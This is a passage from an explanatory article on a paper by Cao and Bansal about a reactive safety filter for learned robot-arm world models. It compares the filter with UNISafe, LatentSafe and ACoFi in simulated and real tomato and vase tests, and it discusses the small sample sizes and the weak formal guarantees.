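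UNISafe had even fewer failures when the model was disturbed, but it often stalled because it kept classifying situations as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before. It pulled the arm back from the vase, but the policy that normally controls the arm had never been trained to resume from there. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than an irreversible failure. That is reasonable for a vase, but in other jobs, such as delivering medicine, not finishing can cause harm.

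The third test used a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The researchers recorded 20 successful and 20 failed attempts under each of three conditions and replayed them with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved.

| Condition | Failures prevented |
|---|---|
| As in training | Many, with every filter |
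| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with LatentSafe and ACoFi |
| Images delayed by 10 steps | Many with the new filter, at least 50% fewer with each of the others |

These runs replayed recorded actions, so the arm's usual policy didn't react to the filter's interventions. They therefore don't show how often the robot would stall or finish the job in normal use, and UNISafe's tendency to stall couldn't appear. The samples are also small, so even a filter that prevented all 20 failures in one condition could have a true failure rate as high as 14% at 95% confidence. UNISafe's extra caution also took more computing time, about 40 milliseconds per step compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters, but that was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

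Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it doesn't cover accidents. With the settings from the simulated arm, it guarantees with 95% probability that the fraction of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most 0.3 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a run of 200 steps, that is 38.5%, and the vase could fall on any one of those steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the maximum radius. The filter's own interventions can break that assumption if those earlier runs contained no recoveries.

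The paper states that the method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantees. It can widen the radius only after a wrong prediction. On a slippery landing, the delivery robot might make one early enough, the first time it brakes. If its model left out the stairwell and the cameras didn't show it, every prediction could be accurate until the robot went over the edge.
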